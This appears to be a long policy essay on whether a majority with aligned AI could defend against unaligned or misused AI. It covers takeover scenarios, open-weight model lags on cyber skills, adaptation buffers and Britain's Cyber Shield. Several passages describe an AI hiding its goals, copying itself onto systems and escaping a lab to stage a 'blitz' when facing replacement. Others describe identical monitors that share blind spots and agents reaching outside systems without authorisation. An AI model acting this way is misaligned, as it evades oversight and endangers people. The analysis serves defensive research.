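Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The one he finds most salient is alignment itself, since people may not learn to build aligned AI that plans as well as unaligned AI does. Lukas Finnveden, replying to the post, sorts most of the eleven into three kinds:

- Some goals are easier to pursue than others. Checking whether an AI has made money is easier than checking whether it has improved people's lives, so simple goals may be easier to build AI systems and institutions for. They may also be easier to coordinate around.
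- The total isn't fixed. A group can threaten to destroy things, or may simply want others to have less. A small group can also leave the work of preventing extinction to larger ones and benefit just as much.
- People want other things besides influence. They want to stay alive, and to stay in touch with the rest of the world without losing their sanity.

Wei Dai adds that people who want everyone dead could build an AI for that purpose. Christiano had thought recklessness was a fairly small problem, because someone who is trying to cause extinction is much more likely to cause it than someone who is merely careless. He agrees that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

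Several of these exceptions would work over decades or longer. A sudden catastrophe depends more on how few resources the minority needs to cause destruction and whether the majority sees the attack coming.

### When destroying is cheaper than building

Taylor's theorem describes how players divide a fixed total, but an attack can shrink the total. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources and one unit of effort can destroy 100 units. The unaligned AI has 1 unit and spends some of it attacking the majority's 99:

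| Effort the AI spends on the attack | What the AI has left | What the majority has left | AI's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 49 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 100% |

In the first three rows, the majority keeps about 99% of whatever remains, as the argument implies. But by the third row it has lost more than 90% of what it started with. An AI that needs nothing from the majority and doesn't mind the destruction could directly cause the outcome in the last row.

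The majority gains nothing by attacking as indiscriminately as the AI, because if even one of its 99 groups did so, it would destroy what the other 98 wanted to keep. If the majority knew where to aim, it could use a targeted attack instead. At the same rate, destroying everything the AI has would take 0.01 units of effort, which the majority could easily spare. When destruction takes little effort, the advantage therefore goes to whichever side can find the other and do without what the attack destroys.

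The AI may not need to attack. Suppose it demands 20 units, and has a 50% chance of destroying everything if the majority refuses. By refusing, the majority would lose about half its resources on average, so conceding looks better, and the AI's share of resources rises from 1% to 21%. The majority can threaten only the AI's 1 unit in return. It might still refuse, because conceding would encourage other threats. Finnveden describes the outcome of such bargaining as unpredictable, which seems right.

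### Hiding and striking first

The majority couldn't carry out the plan "stay hidden, then attack without warning", even though it could easily think of it. Nobody can hide 99% of the world's resources, and the majority can't strike first at an AI it doesn't know exists. Christiano's reply to Wei Dai deals with plans the majority can't observe, but it doesn't help when the majority is unaware of the AI itself. After a successful first strike, the majority may have nothing left to respond with.

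### What people need to stay alive

People need food, clean air and medicine, and institutions that keep supplying them, while a computer needs none of these directly. A pandemic could kill most people in the majority and leave every data centre intact. The majority has no equivalent weapon that would disable unaligned AI and spare people.

This difference is smaller while AI depends on human labour. People have to run the power stations and replace broken parts, so an AI that killed most people before it had robots for this work would soon shut down. This protection weakens as factories and repairs become automated.

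In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd discusses Steve Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Herd says the essay concentrates on an unaligned AI that attacks early and without restraint, before society has secured its networks. The main danger in this scenario is that the AI triggers a full nuclear war.

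If an uncontrolled AI could take over the majority's weapons, most of its destructive power would come from those arsenals. It wouldn't need uranium or a missile factory, so the material barrier that stopped Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda would not stop it. Having 99% of the resources would do little to protect the majority if those resources include thousands of nuclear warheads that the AI could use against it.

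Herd finds this scenario less likely than Byrnes does. He expects developers mostly to succeed in making AI follow instructions, and expects the first groups that control powerful AI to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Timing also matters, because the same AI would have a much harder task if states secured their warning and command systems first.

### Law and conscience

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025) asks whether aligned AI could protect people from unaligned or hostile AI powerful enough to take over the world. The paper emphasises that an aligned AI answers to people who have to obey the law, whereas an unaligned AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into working for it.

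What a defensive AI may do depends on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but can do little outside them. The police can act only within their own territory and after somebody breaks a law, so they would have no grounds to intervene against an AI that gained power purely through lawful persuasion. An army can act abroad, but its target may treat the intervention as an act of war. A secret service has more freedom, but its actions could cause escalation if discovered. Barten and Martin also consider an AI that takes over the functions of a state, which would have the most freedom but also be the most dangerous if unaligned.

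The owner of the attacking AI may also object. Some people might want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better, and others might not believe it is dangerous. Defenders would then need legal authority to override the owner.

Wei Dai suggests that an unaligned AI might also exploit the majority's moral restraint by choosing a strategy that the majority would refuse to copy because it causes great suffering. Christiano isn't sure that this is possible.

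If obeying the law made the majority's spending only a tenth as effective, a 99-to-1 advantage would still give it the equivalent of about ten times the AI's resources. The law is a greater problem when it forbids the only measure that would work, such as disabling a data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate. Defenders who obey the law also have advantages that a fugitive AI lacks, including public trust and help from the authorities.

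Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but it might then become a second uncontrolled AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that an AI in charge of cyber defence might interpret its orders broadly and attack any system it classified as hostile.

### The cost of making AI safe

Aligned AI may achieve less than unaligned AI with the same resources, because developers have to test it and people have to check its decisions. Wei Dai points out that an AI limited to actions its user can understand can't use strategies too complex for people to follow. Christiano answers that users could judge a proposal with help from other AI systems instead of working everything out themselves. It is unclear how well this would work under pressure.

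Over a long contest, a small reduction in the majority's growth rate can do more harm than a large loss at the start. If safety measures halve the majority's effective resources once, it still has 49.5 times as much as the AI, or about 98% of the total. If they instead slow its growth, so that its resources increase by 50% a year while the AI's double, the AI draws level in about 16 years.

Competition may also tempt people to drop the safety measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. The majority could then not match its rival's growth without losing control of its own systems.

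### Is it really 99 to 1?

All these calculations assume that the majority's AI systems act in its interest. If many of them are copies of a few models, they may share a hidden flaw. Suppose 40% of the majority's systems run on one model, and a flaw makes them act against their users. The split is then about 59 to 41, and the majority may not know it. Christiano also worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

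An AI doesn't have to be far more intelligent than people to overpower them. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and hold more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) criticises analyses that compare one attacker with one defender, because they miss harm that arises from many AI systems interacting.

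*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the observation that humanity has all the power today, so it would have to make a mistake to lose it. That is encouraging only if people notice the mistake in time, and experts disagree about whether people would detect misaligned AI before it gained control. In 2026, AI agents under test at leading laboratories reached outside systems without authorisation, which shows that the danger can come from the side with most of the resources.

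### Two ways a takeover could happen

Barten and Martin describe two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments come to depend on an AI that hides its real goals. It gradually gains control of factories and other physical resources, then strikes suddenly, perhaps with biological weapons or large numbers of robots, and disables the military command. By then it may control far more than 1%, so the majority's best chance is to detect it earlier.

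In the second scenario, which Barten and Martin call a "blitz", an AI escapes from the laboratory. It is better than people at something such as hacking, but only about as good as they are at long-term planning. It attacks power, finance and communications, or uses blackmail to create chaos in which it can survive. It then pays or blackmails people to build robots or do other work for it. Such an attack would exploit existing weaknesses. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that some infrastructure software stays outdated because its developer has gone out of business.

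A blitz would probably fail, but Barten and Martin give several reasons why an AI might attempt one rather than wait. The AI may face replacement within months, so even a small chance of success is better than none. It may also overestimate its chances, or want something short of world domination.

They recommend several imperfect layers of defence, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If four layers each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.16% get through. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a study of finance, points out that identical AI monitors share the same weaknesses. If all four layers use the same model and miss the same attacks, up to 20% get through. The study recommends building the monitors on different foundations instead of adding more copies. It also finds that defensive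 AI helps against irreversible, system-wide harm only by preventing it, because detection and response come too late.

Layers of defence don't help if an attacker can go around them. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" holds that if an AI can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This follows from the meaning of "sufficient for a takeover." Suppose there are five such domains and the majority has a 95% chance of holding each one. If the AI can try all five, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 23% chance of winning at least one.

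Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring offence and cybersecurity as moderately favouring it, though they call these ratings speculative. They find the balance unclear or dependent on context in persuasion, physical defence and economic competition.

Their remedies include defences for each domain, monitoring of AI systems, and tools that help people make decisions quickly. Aligned AI could also take over enough of the economy to leave little room for an unaligned rival, but the rival could still turn to crime. They also note that most of these fields already have specialists.

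Barten and Martin imagine a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 that passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself onto connected systems. Independent monitors notice unusual network traffic and computer use, and an emergency team isolates its servers before it can do more. The defence succeeds because Barten and Martin assume that the monitors see the right signs and the team acts in time. It might fail against an AI that spread more slowly or controlled the monitors. They conclude that the offense-defense balance remains uncertain, and that people could face an existential threat from AI even after solving alignment.

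### The advantage of the least restrained

Herd reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that alignment mostly works. He expects the first very capable AI systems to follow the instructions of whoever controls them, because this is easier to achieve than making AI care about everyone's values and because the people in charge would like it. The danger then comes from the instructions those people give.

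The first group to have such an AI could try to stop anyone else from building one, which AI researchers call a pivotal act. Herd doubts it will. If AI improves fairly slowly, the group would need conventional methods such as sabotaging rival projects through their software, and an attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. More groups would then acquire AI that can improve its own design. Eventually, someone would tell their AI to hide, build robot factories, improve itself and take over.

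Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. The players can't learn from earlier rounds, because the first to attack without restraint probably wins. A cautious group that waits in order to limit civilian deaths may lose to one that doesn't care about them. As the number of groups grows, so does the chance that one of them will attack.

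One commenter sees a contradiction in this. The first attacker can keep its victory only by preventing rivals, so if the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible. The reply is that a pivotal act may be possible but so bloody that responsible people put it off, leaving someone worse to carry it out. This resolves the contradiction, but the argument then depends on how much bloodshed a pivotal act requires, which nobody knows.

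Another commenter doubts that attackers have such a large advantage in any field except biotechnology. Others expect AI advisers to warn their users that a race would end in disaster, or expect the remaining groups to unite against an aggressor. Herd isn't convinced that these ideas solve the problem. He thinks people might survive for a while with a handful of AI systems under a few governments, and hopes that those governments would agree to stop further development and share the benefits.

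The argument seems strongest if a group can expand for a long time without anyone noticing. Robot factories use land, electricity and materials, and whoever builds them must get these from a world that others control.

### What the majority can do

The majority owns nearly all the computers an unaligned AI could run on, and can disconnect them if it discovers the AI in time. Suppose a hidden AI starts with a ten-thousandth of the majority's resources and doubles its own every month, while the majority's stay the same. The AI catches up in about 13 months. It has about a 5% chance of staying hidden that long if the majority has a 20% chance of discovering it each month, and about a 50% chance if the monthly chance of discovery is 5%.

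Growth should also make the uncontrolled AI easier to discover, since a larger operation uses more power and leaves more traces. But discovery is enough only if the majority can shut down every copy, and an AI that can cause a catastrophe with few resources doesn't need to catch up first.

Governments could act even earlier, by stopping a dangerous project before anyone runs the system. Barten and Martin point out that this takes political support, with or without defensive AI. They think this support is missing mainly because the public knows too little about the risk.

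Other AI systems might also help stop an uncontrolled one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies through which AI agents could legally own property and trade. Courts could confiscate the assets of an agent that misbehaved, and agents that profited from the arrangement would have a reason to help stop any agent that threatened it. However, an agent could behave well for years while legally gathering resources for a takeover, as in Barten and Martin's first scenario.

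A premature attack could leave the majority safer if the majority survives and learns from it. Suppose the first attack has a 1% chance of success, and after each failure the majority improves its defenses enough to halve the next attack's chance. The total risk from any number of attacks then stays below 2%. Without these improvements, the total risk would keep growing with every attack.

Commenting on Barten and Martin's proposals, Herd expects such defences to work against AI of roughly human ability, but not against AI that can invent far better strategies than people can. He thinks they would provide months or years of safety, which might be crucial if people used the time to find a more lasting solution.

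## The months before a capability spreads

The majority also gains time from being richer, because whoever spends the most on AI usually reaches a new capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of training becoming cheaper as chips and methods improve. More actors can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), but everyone also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), so the largest spenders stay ahead.

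Suppose it costs $1 billion today to train a model with some dangerous capability, and the cost falls by two thirds every year. A group with $10 million could afford it after a little over four years. By then, a developer still spending $1 billion could train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. Until the smaller group can afford it, only rich developers have the capability, and they can study it, warn others and help them prepare.

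A better model protects the majority only if they can use it to stop attacks made with the older one. If the older model is enough to design a pandemic pathogen, having a better model won't by itself cure the people who are infected.

A small group rarely has to wait four years, because it doesn't have to train the model itself. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The lead therefore depends on how soon one of these companies matches the best closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Hardware adds a little delay. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

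### How long is the lead?

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the lag in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Their test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of resampled scores. When they required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months.

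Open models may lag closed ones by longer than public tests suggest. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests can exaggerate it when open models are poorly hosted. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, which may make the lag longer.

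*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer, shorter figure, based on release dates and scores on a single index of general ability. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came out on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and the best American open model was 177 days behind. The 64-day gap matters most to defenders, because anyone could download Kimi once those days had passed.

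Two 2026 studies measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, they did about as well as closed models released four and five months before them. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against applying the findings beyond cyber skills. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch built its cyber index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can construct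 attacks.

An average can hide a large gap on the hardest tasks, and that gap can close quickly. In July, the best closed models took full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine in 20 of 41 tasks, while the open model Kimi K3 managed none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3 came out the next month. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in Anthropic's tests on the same engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

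Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. If it kept to that schedule, the lead on this one test was 143 days, counted from the announcement of Mythos in April. That is just under five months, and Anthropic had expected the lead to last at least six.

### What defenders can finish in time

| Defence | Time it takes | Does a lead of four to seven months cover it? |
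|---|---|---|
| Fixing the flaws an AI model found in Firefox | Under three months | Yes |
| Getting a fix to the slowest Firefox users | Several months | Perhaps |
| Building enough interceptors for a faster drone | Up to six months | Barely |
| Developing the first COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days | No |
| Giving half the world's people a first dose | About ten months more | No |
| Refitting half of all buildings | 50 years at 1% a year | No |

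The first row is based on Mozilla's work on AI-found flaws from February to April 2026. The second is a rough guide. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps bug details private for several months to protect people who update late. Drone manufacturers gave the six-month estimate, and the vaccination figure comes from Our World in Data. The last row uses the European Commission's 2020 estimate that about 1% of the EU's buildings get energy renovations each year. Installing air filters is much easier than insulating walls, but even at ten times that rate, filters would take five years to reach half the buildings.

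Software is the best case for the majority. Suppose defenders use a new model to find a flaw in 30 days, then take 14 days to fix it and 60 to get most users to install the fix. The total is 104 days, within the 143-day lead. But if a maintainer takes 90 days to read the report of the flaw, the total is 194 days and the fix comes too late. A lead of this length is therefore long enough for well-staffed companies but not for many volunteer projects.

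Once the weights are public, defenders have much less time to deal with each new flaw. For an Epoch experiment described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the public changes to Firefox's code, which include security fixes that users haven't received yet. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer just by getting them to visit a web page. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the study, adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. The same approach failed against Chrome, even after about $100,000 of spending.

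Keeping source code private may not help much. When Anthropic had Mythos study 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose code isn't public, Mythos built complete attacks from 8 of them.

Defenders can repair a software flaw once a model finds it, but a model that could help design a pathogen doesn't show them which one to expect. In biology, the majority can therefore use its lead only for broad defences such as masks and cleaner air.

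Biological attackers also need longer to act. If a group took a year to make a pathogen after downloading a model, a five-month lead would give the majority 17 months. That would be enough time to buy masks and perhaps add vaccine factories, but not to refit most buildings. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in biological skills as carefully as in cyber skills, so the five-month figure may be wrong too.

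### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't stop a capability from spreading for long, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling and the controls would have to become increasingly intrusive. She wants them to treat the first appearance of a worrying capability as the start of a countdown and to use the time to make society more resilient.

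One objection is that the buffer may be too short. In November 2024, Time's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported Epoch's estimate that open models were about a year behind, and described the lag as a window for assessing new capabilities. Epoch's later index gives an average lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025. That period includes the date of the earlier estimate, so the lag has fallen less than the two figures suggest. On either measure, the buffer is shorter than most of the times in the table.

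Henry Papadatos, who leads the non-profit SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the people who most need to adapt are the slowest to do so. He says a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Defenders also need to be warned when a capability first appears. If a developer doesn't test for it, or finds it and doesn't disclose it, defenders unknowingly lose some of their time to prepare.

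The alternative remains weak despite these objections. If the cost of training falls by two thirds a year, a ban on open weights would delay a group with $10 million by a few years, and someone would still have to build the defences. But a few years would make a large difference to the bottom half of the table. The case for slowing the spread is therefore much stronger in biology than in software, and Toner's approach works best where a few months are enough.

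### Staged access and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can make better use of the lead by giving defenders a new capability first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. In November it offered selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research. Security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using it, according to an OpenAI announcement reported in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

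AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off Astra's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave Astra a better starting position than AISI had intended. If open models stay six to seven months behind, people will be able to download a model with similar skills in March or April 2027.

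It is hard to tell how much defenders gain from early access. Mediafax describes a study in which 13 large American firms with access to Mythos disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms without access. But they disclosed only about 40% more than 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may already have been unusually good at finding flaws, and disclosing a flaw is only the first step towards removing it.

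A restricted model may also be only slightly better than an openly available one. The testing company Vals measured how well models could break into simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved users can get, met about 81% of the objectives and cost $17 to $46 a run. An open DeepSeek model met 73% and cost $2 to $3 a run. The gap was larger in the harder of Vals's two tests, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

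### If someone steals the weights

The lead lasts only while the closed weights stay secret. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. The lead would end immediately for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief published the files.

If thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model's weights each month, the weights have only a 53% chance of staying secure for six months. Reducing the monthly risk to 1% raises that chance to 94%, so a developer's security can protect its lead as much as its access policy can.

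A state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so small groups might gain nothing for a while. A criminal gang might sell them instead. An undetected theft would be the most dangerous kind, because defenders would keep planning as if they still had months to prepare.

Rivals can also narrow the gap without theft by training their own model on a closed model's answers. This copies some abilities better than others, and the rival's model usually remains weaker than the original, whereas a thief gets the whole model at once.

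### When does publishing help defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing research that people could misuse does more for defenders than for attackers. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway and can put it to use. It also depends on whether publication leads more people to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. Software and biology come out roughly like this:

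| Question | A software flaw | A method for making a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Often, since they search the same code | Less often, since few have the expertise |
| Can they use it? | Usually, and AI makes it easier | Only with materials and laboratory skill |
| Will publication bring in people to solve the problem? | Yes, the maker and outside researchers | Yes, but there are fewer of them |
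| Is there a good solution? | Nearly always | Possibly, after long research |
| Can it reach everyone? | Copies cost almost nothing, but users must install them | It needs factories, distribution and consent |

Only the factor in the second row clearly makes publication safer in biology, and AI could weaken it by replacing some of the skill. The factors in the other rows favour disclosing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy the disclosure habits of computer security. Many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, such as a reader's trust in a forged document, that can't be fixed by sending out a patch.

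Deciding whether to publish a model's weights is harder. A researcher can publish a software flaw and keep quiet about a pathogen, but a general-purpose model may help with both.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that restricted access leaves most defenders out. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody can predict the next victim. Most states and companies are not approved, and open models may be their only realistic basis for defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

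Even paying customers can't always rely on closed models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that these models may refuse legitimate security work, or quietly do it badly because of hidden restrictions. Their company sells security testing, so it has an interest in cheap models that follow instructions, but hospitals that want to test their own networks share that interest. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers, without sending private data to a supplier that might change or withdraw the service. AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research. Open models are also far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for a closed model and $0.28 for DeepSeek's.

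A broader argument for open weights is about power. If only closed models are legal, a few companies and the governments with authority over them decide who may defend themselves and with what. They could favour their allies or cut off a country in a dispute, and the governments could use the best tools against their own citizens, while no one else would have a comparable system. Open weights protect a small country that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing, because nobody can take them back.

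AISI also worries that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once people have their own copies. In Anthropic's tests, simple changes to GLM-5.3's weights weakened its refusals and left most of its abilities intact. A release also gives the model to everyone who might misuse it, even if they are a small share of its users.

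The two sides disagree most about how much harm would follow. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He based this on GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious flaws and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert still largely holds his view, but he is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" may undersell an expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also notes that an attack like Epoch's on Firefox is only one step, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

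His evidence supports an April release less than it seems to. Defenders with early access had spent nearly five months finding and fixing flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. In *A year to fix security*, jyn credits Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme with using that time well. A release in April would have given attackers the same ability while most of those flaws were still unfixed. The calm in September may therefore be evidence for restricting a model first and tolerating open versions later.

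Z.ai took a small step in that direction. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights for two weeks. That is long enough to start looking for flaws, but far less than the 104 days that defenders needed in the example above. Defenders had the rest of that time only because a closed model had reached the capability first, and closed models may not be as far ahead of Z.ai's next model.

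## Proposals to build defences first

A lead helps the majority only if defenders have something useful to build while it lasts. Several writers therefore propose that the majority fund technologies that help defenders, and deploy them before everyone has the capabilities that help attackers.

### Which technologies count as defensive?

Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in a 2002 article on existential risks. He thought nobody could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He wanted them to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons.

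Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this idea into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as wind power does when it replaces coal. They advise funders to speed up all three, and suggest that delaying technologies that increase risk may also help. Because these categories depend on how one technology changes the danger from another, an analyst can't classify a technology by looking at it alone.

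Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He was responding to people who want to speed up technology in general. He calls for faster progress in physical protection, defence against disease, cybersecurity, and tools that help people judge information. His test is whether a technology makes defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon might make a catastrophe less likely, but it would fail this test.

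Buterin, the best-known advocate of accelerating defence, worries in his 2025 restatement, *d/acc: one year later*, that defensive technologies won't be enough if very powerful AI arrives soon. He would first make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to pause. Chips for large-scale AI would keep running only if three international bodies approved it every week. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

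These tests are hard to apply to a tool that both sides can use. In the simple model where an attacker's success equals its share of total spending, an attacker with 1 unit against 99 has an expected success of 1%. Suppose a new tool makes attackers twice as productive and defenders three times as productive. Once both sides have it, the attacker's expected success falls to about 0.7%, so the tool favours defence even though it doubled what attackers can do. But if only the attackers have adopted it, their expected success rises to about 2%. Whether a technology favours defence can therefore depend on who adopts it first.

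### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain's Cyber Shield, a plan to defend the country's most important computer networks with AI agents, is an example of building defences first. The government announced it in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that in May the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said the shield should be running within five years and would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance.

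The design pairs two kinds of agent. "Red" agents probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses, and "blue" agents defend the same systems in real time. In July the NCSC set out six requirements, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for organisations to use it on live systems.
- Agents that stay under each organisation's control but can communicate securely and take part in national operations.
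- Agents that find flaws and deal with them on a scale that people can't manage.
- Agents that use information from other organisations, as it comes in, to detect and contain intruders.
- Automated scanning of important British internet addresses for exposed flaws.
- Automated national countermeasures, such as blocking domains known to be malicious.

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC said some of the functions need significant research progress.

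Funding so far is modest. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allots £60 million to the Cyber Shield, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security companies. Part of the rest will pay for planning a regulatory sandbox, where organisations could test defensive agents in a controlled setting. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describes the £60 million as funding for a first phase. A separate centre for finding vulnerabilities gets £70 million. Computer Weekly gives an estimated cost of £1.5 billion for the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. That is 25 times the funding for the Cyber Shield's first phase, so the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such attack by four percentage points.

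By November the Cyber Shield was a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the platform and data, and companies build the defensive tools, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. TechUK, the industry's trade association, was still asking how its members could take part. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury had not said when the tools would go into use or how far they would act without human oversight.

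### What the Cyber Shield would change

If the Cyber Shield works, it should help most with getting the defence in place in time. Suppose an intruder attacks 1,000 organisations one after another using the same method, and each has a 5% chance of noticing. If nobody shares what they see, the intruder gets into about 950. If the first organisation to notice can instantly protect all the others, the intruder gets into only about 19. If the others need an hour to react, and the intruder attacks another 100 in that hour, the total is about 114. An intruder who attacks all 1,000 at the same moment still gets into about 950, because any warning comes too late.

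National scanning could also help the defence cover more of its targets by finding forgotten systems that are visible from the internet. Rapid blocking could limit damage that spreads by itself, as WannaCry's did. But the Cyber Shield would do little to find or deter attackers before they reach a British network. It also can't make a successful break-in harmless, so cutting the number of break-ins from 950 to 19 isn't enough where a single one would be a catastrophe.

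These gains depend on letting agents act quickly, which worries the NCSC's Dave Chismon. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he wants more research on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action is low-risk. For instance, an organisation might use AI to prove that it knows every route customers use to connect before it lets an agent close any others. Until researchers can do this, people will have to approve many steps, and in the example above that hour of delay causes most of the break-ins.

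Speed also makes mistakes worse, because a mistaken block would affect the whole country if every organisation applied it automatically. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asks what will happen to the flaws that a national scanner finds. His question is fair, since maintainers fell thousands of reports behind during Project Glasswing.

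The proposal only partly meets Buterin's political condition. Letting each organisation control its own agents fits his preference for decentralised defence, but the common platform would be less decentralised because a government agency would run it and could block parts of the internet nationwide.

### Can anyone tell in advance what favours defence?

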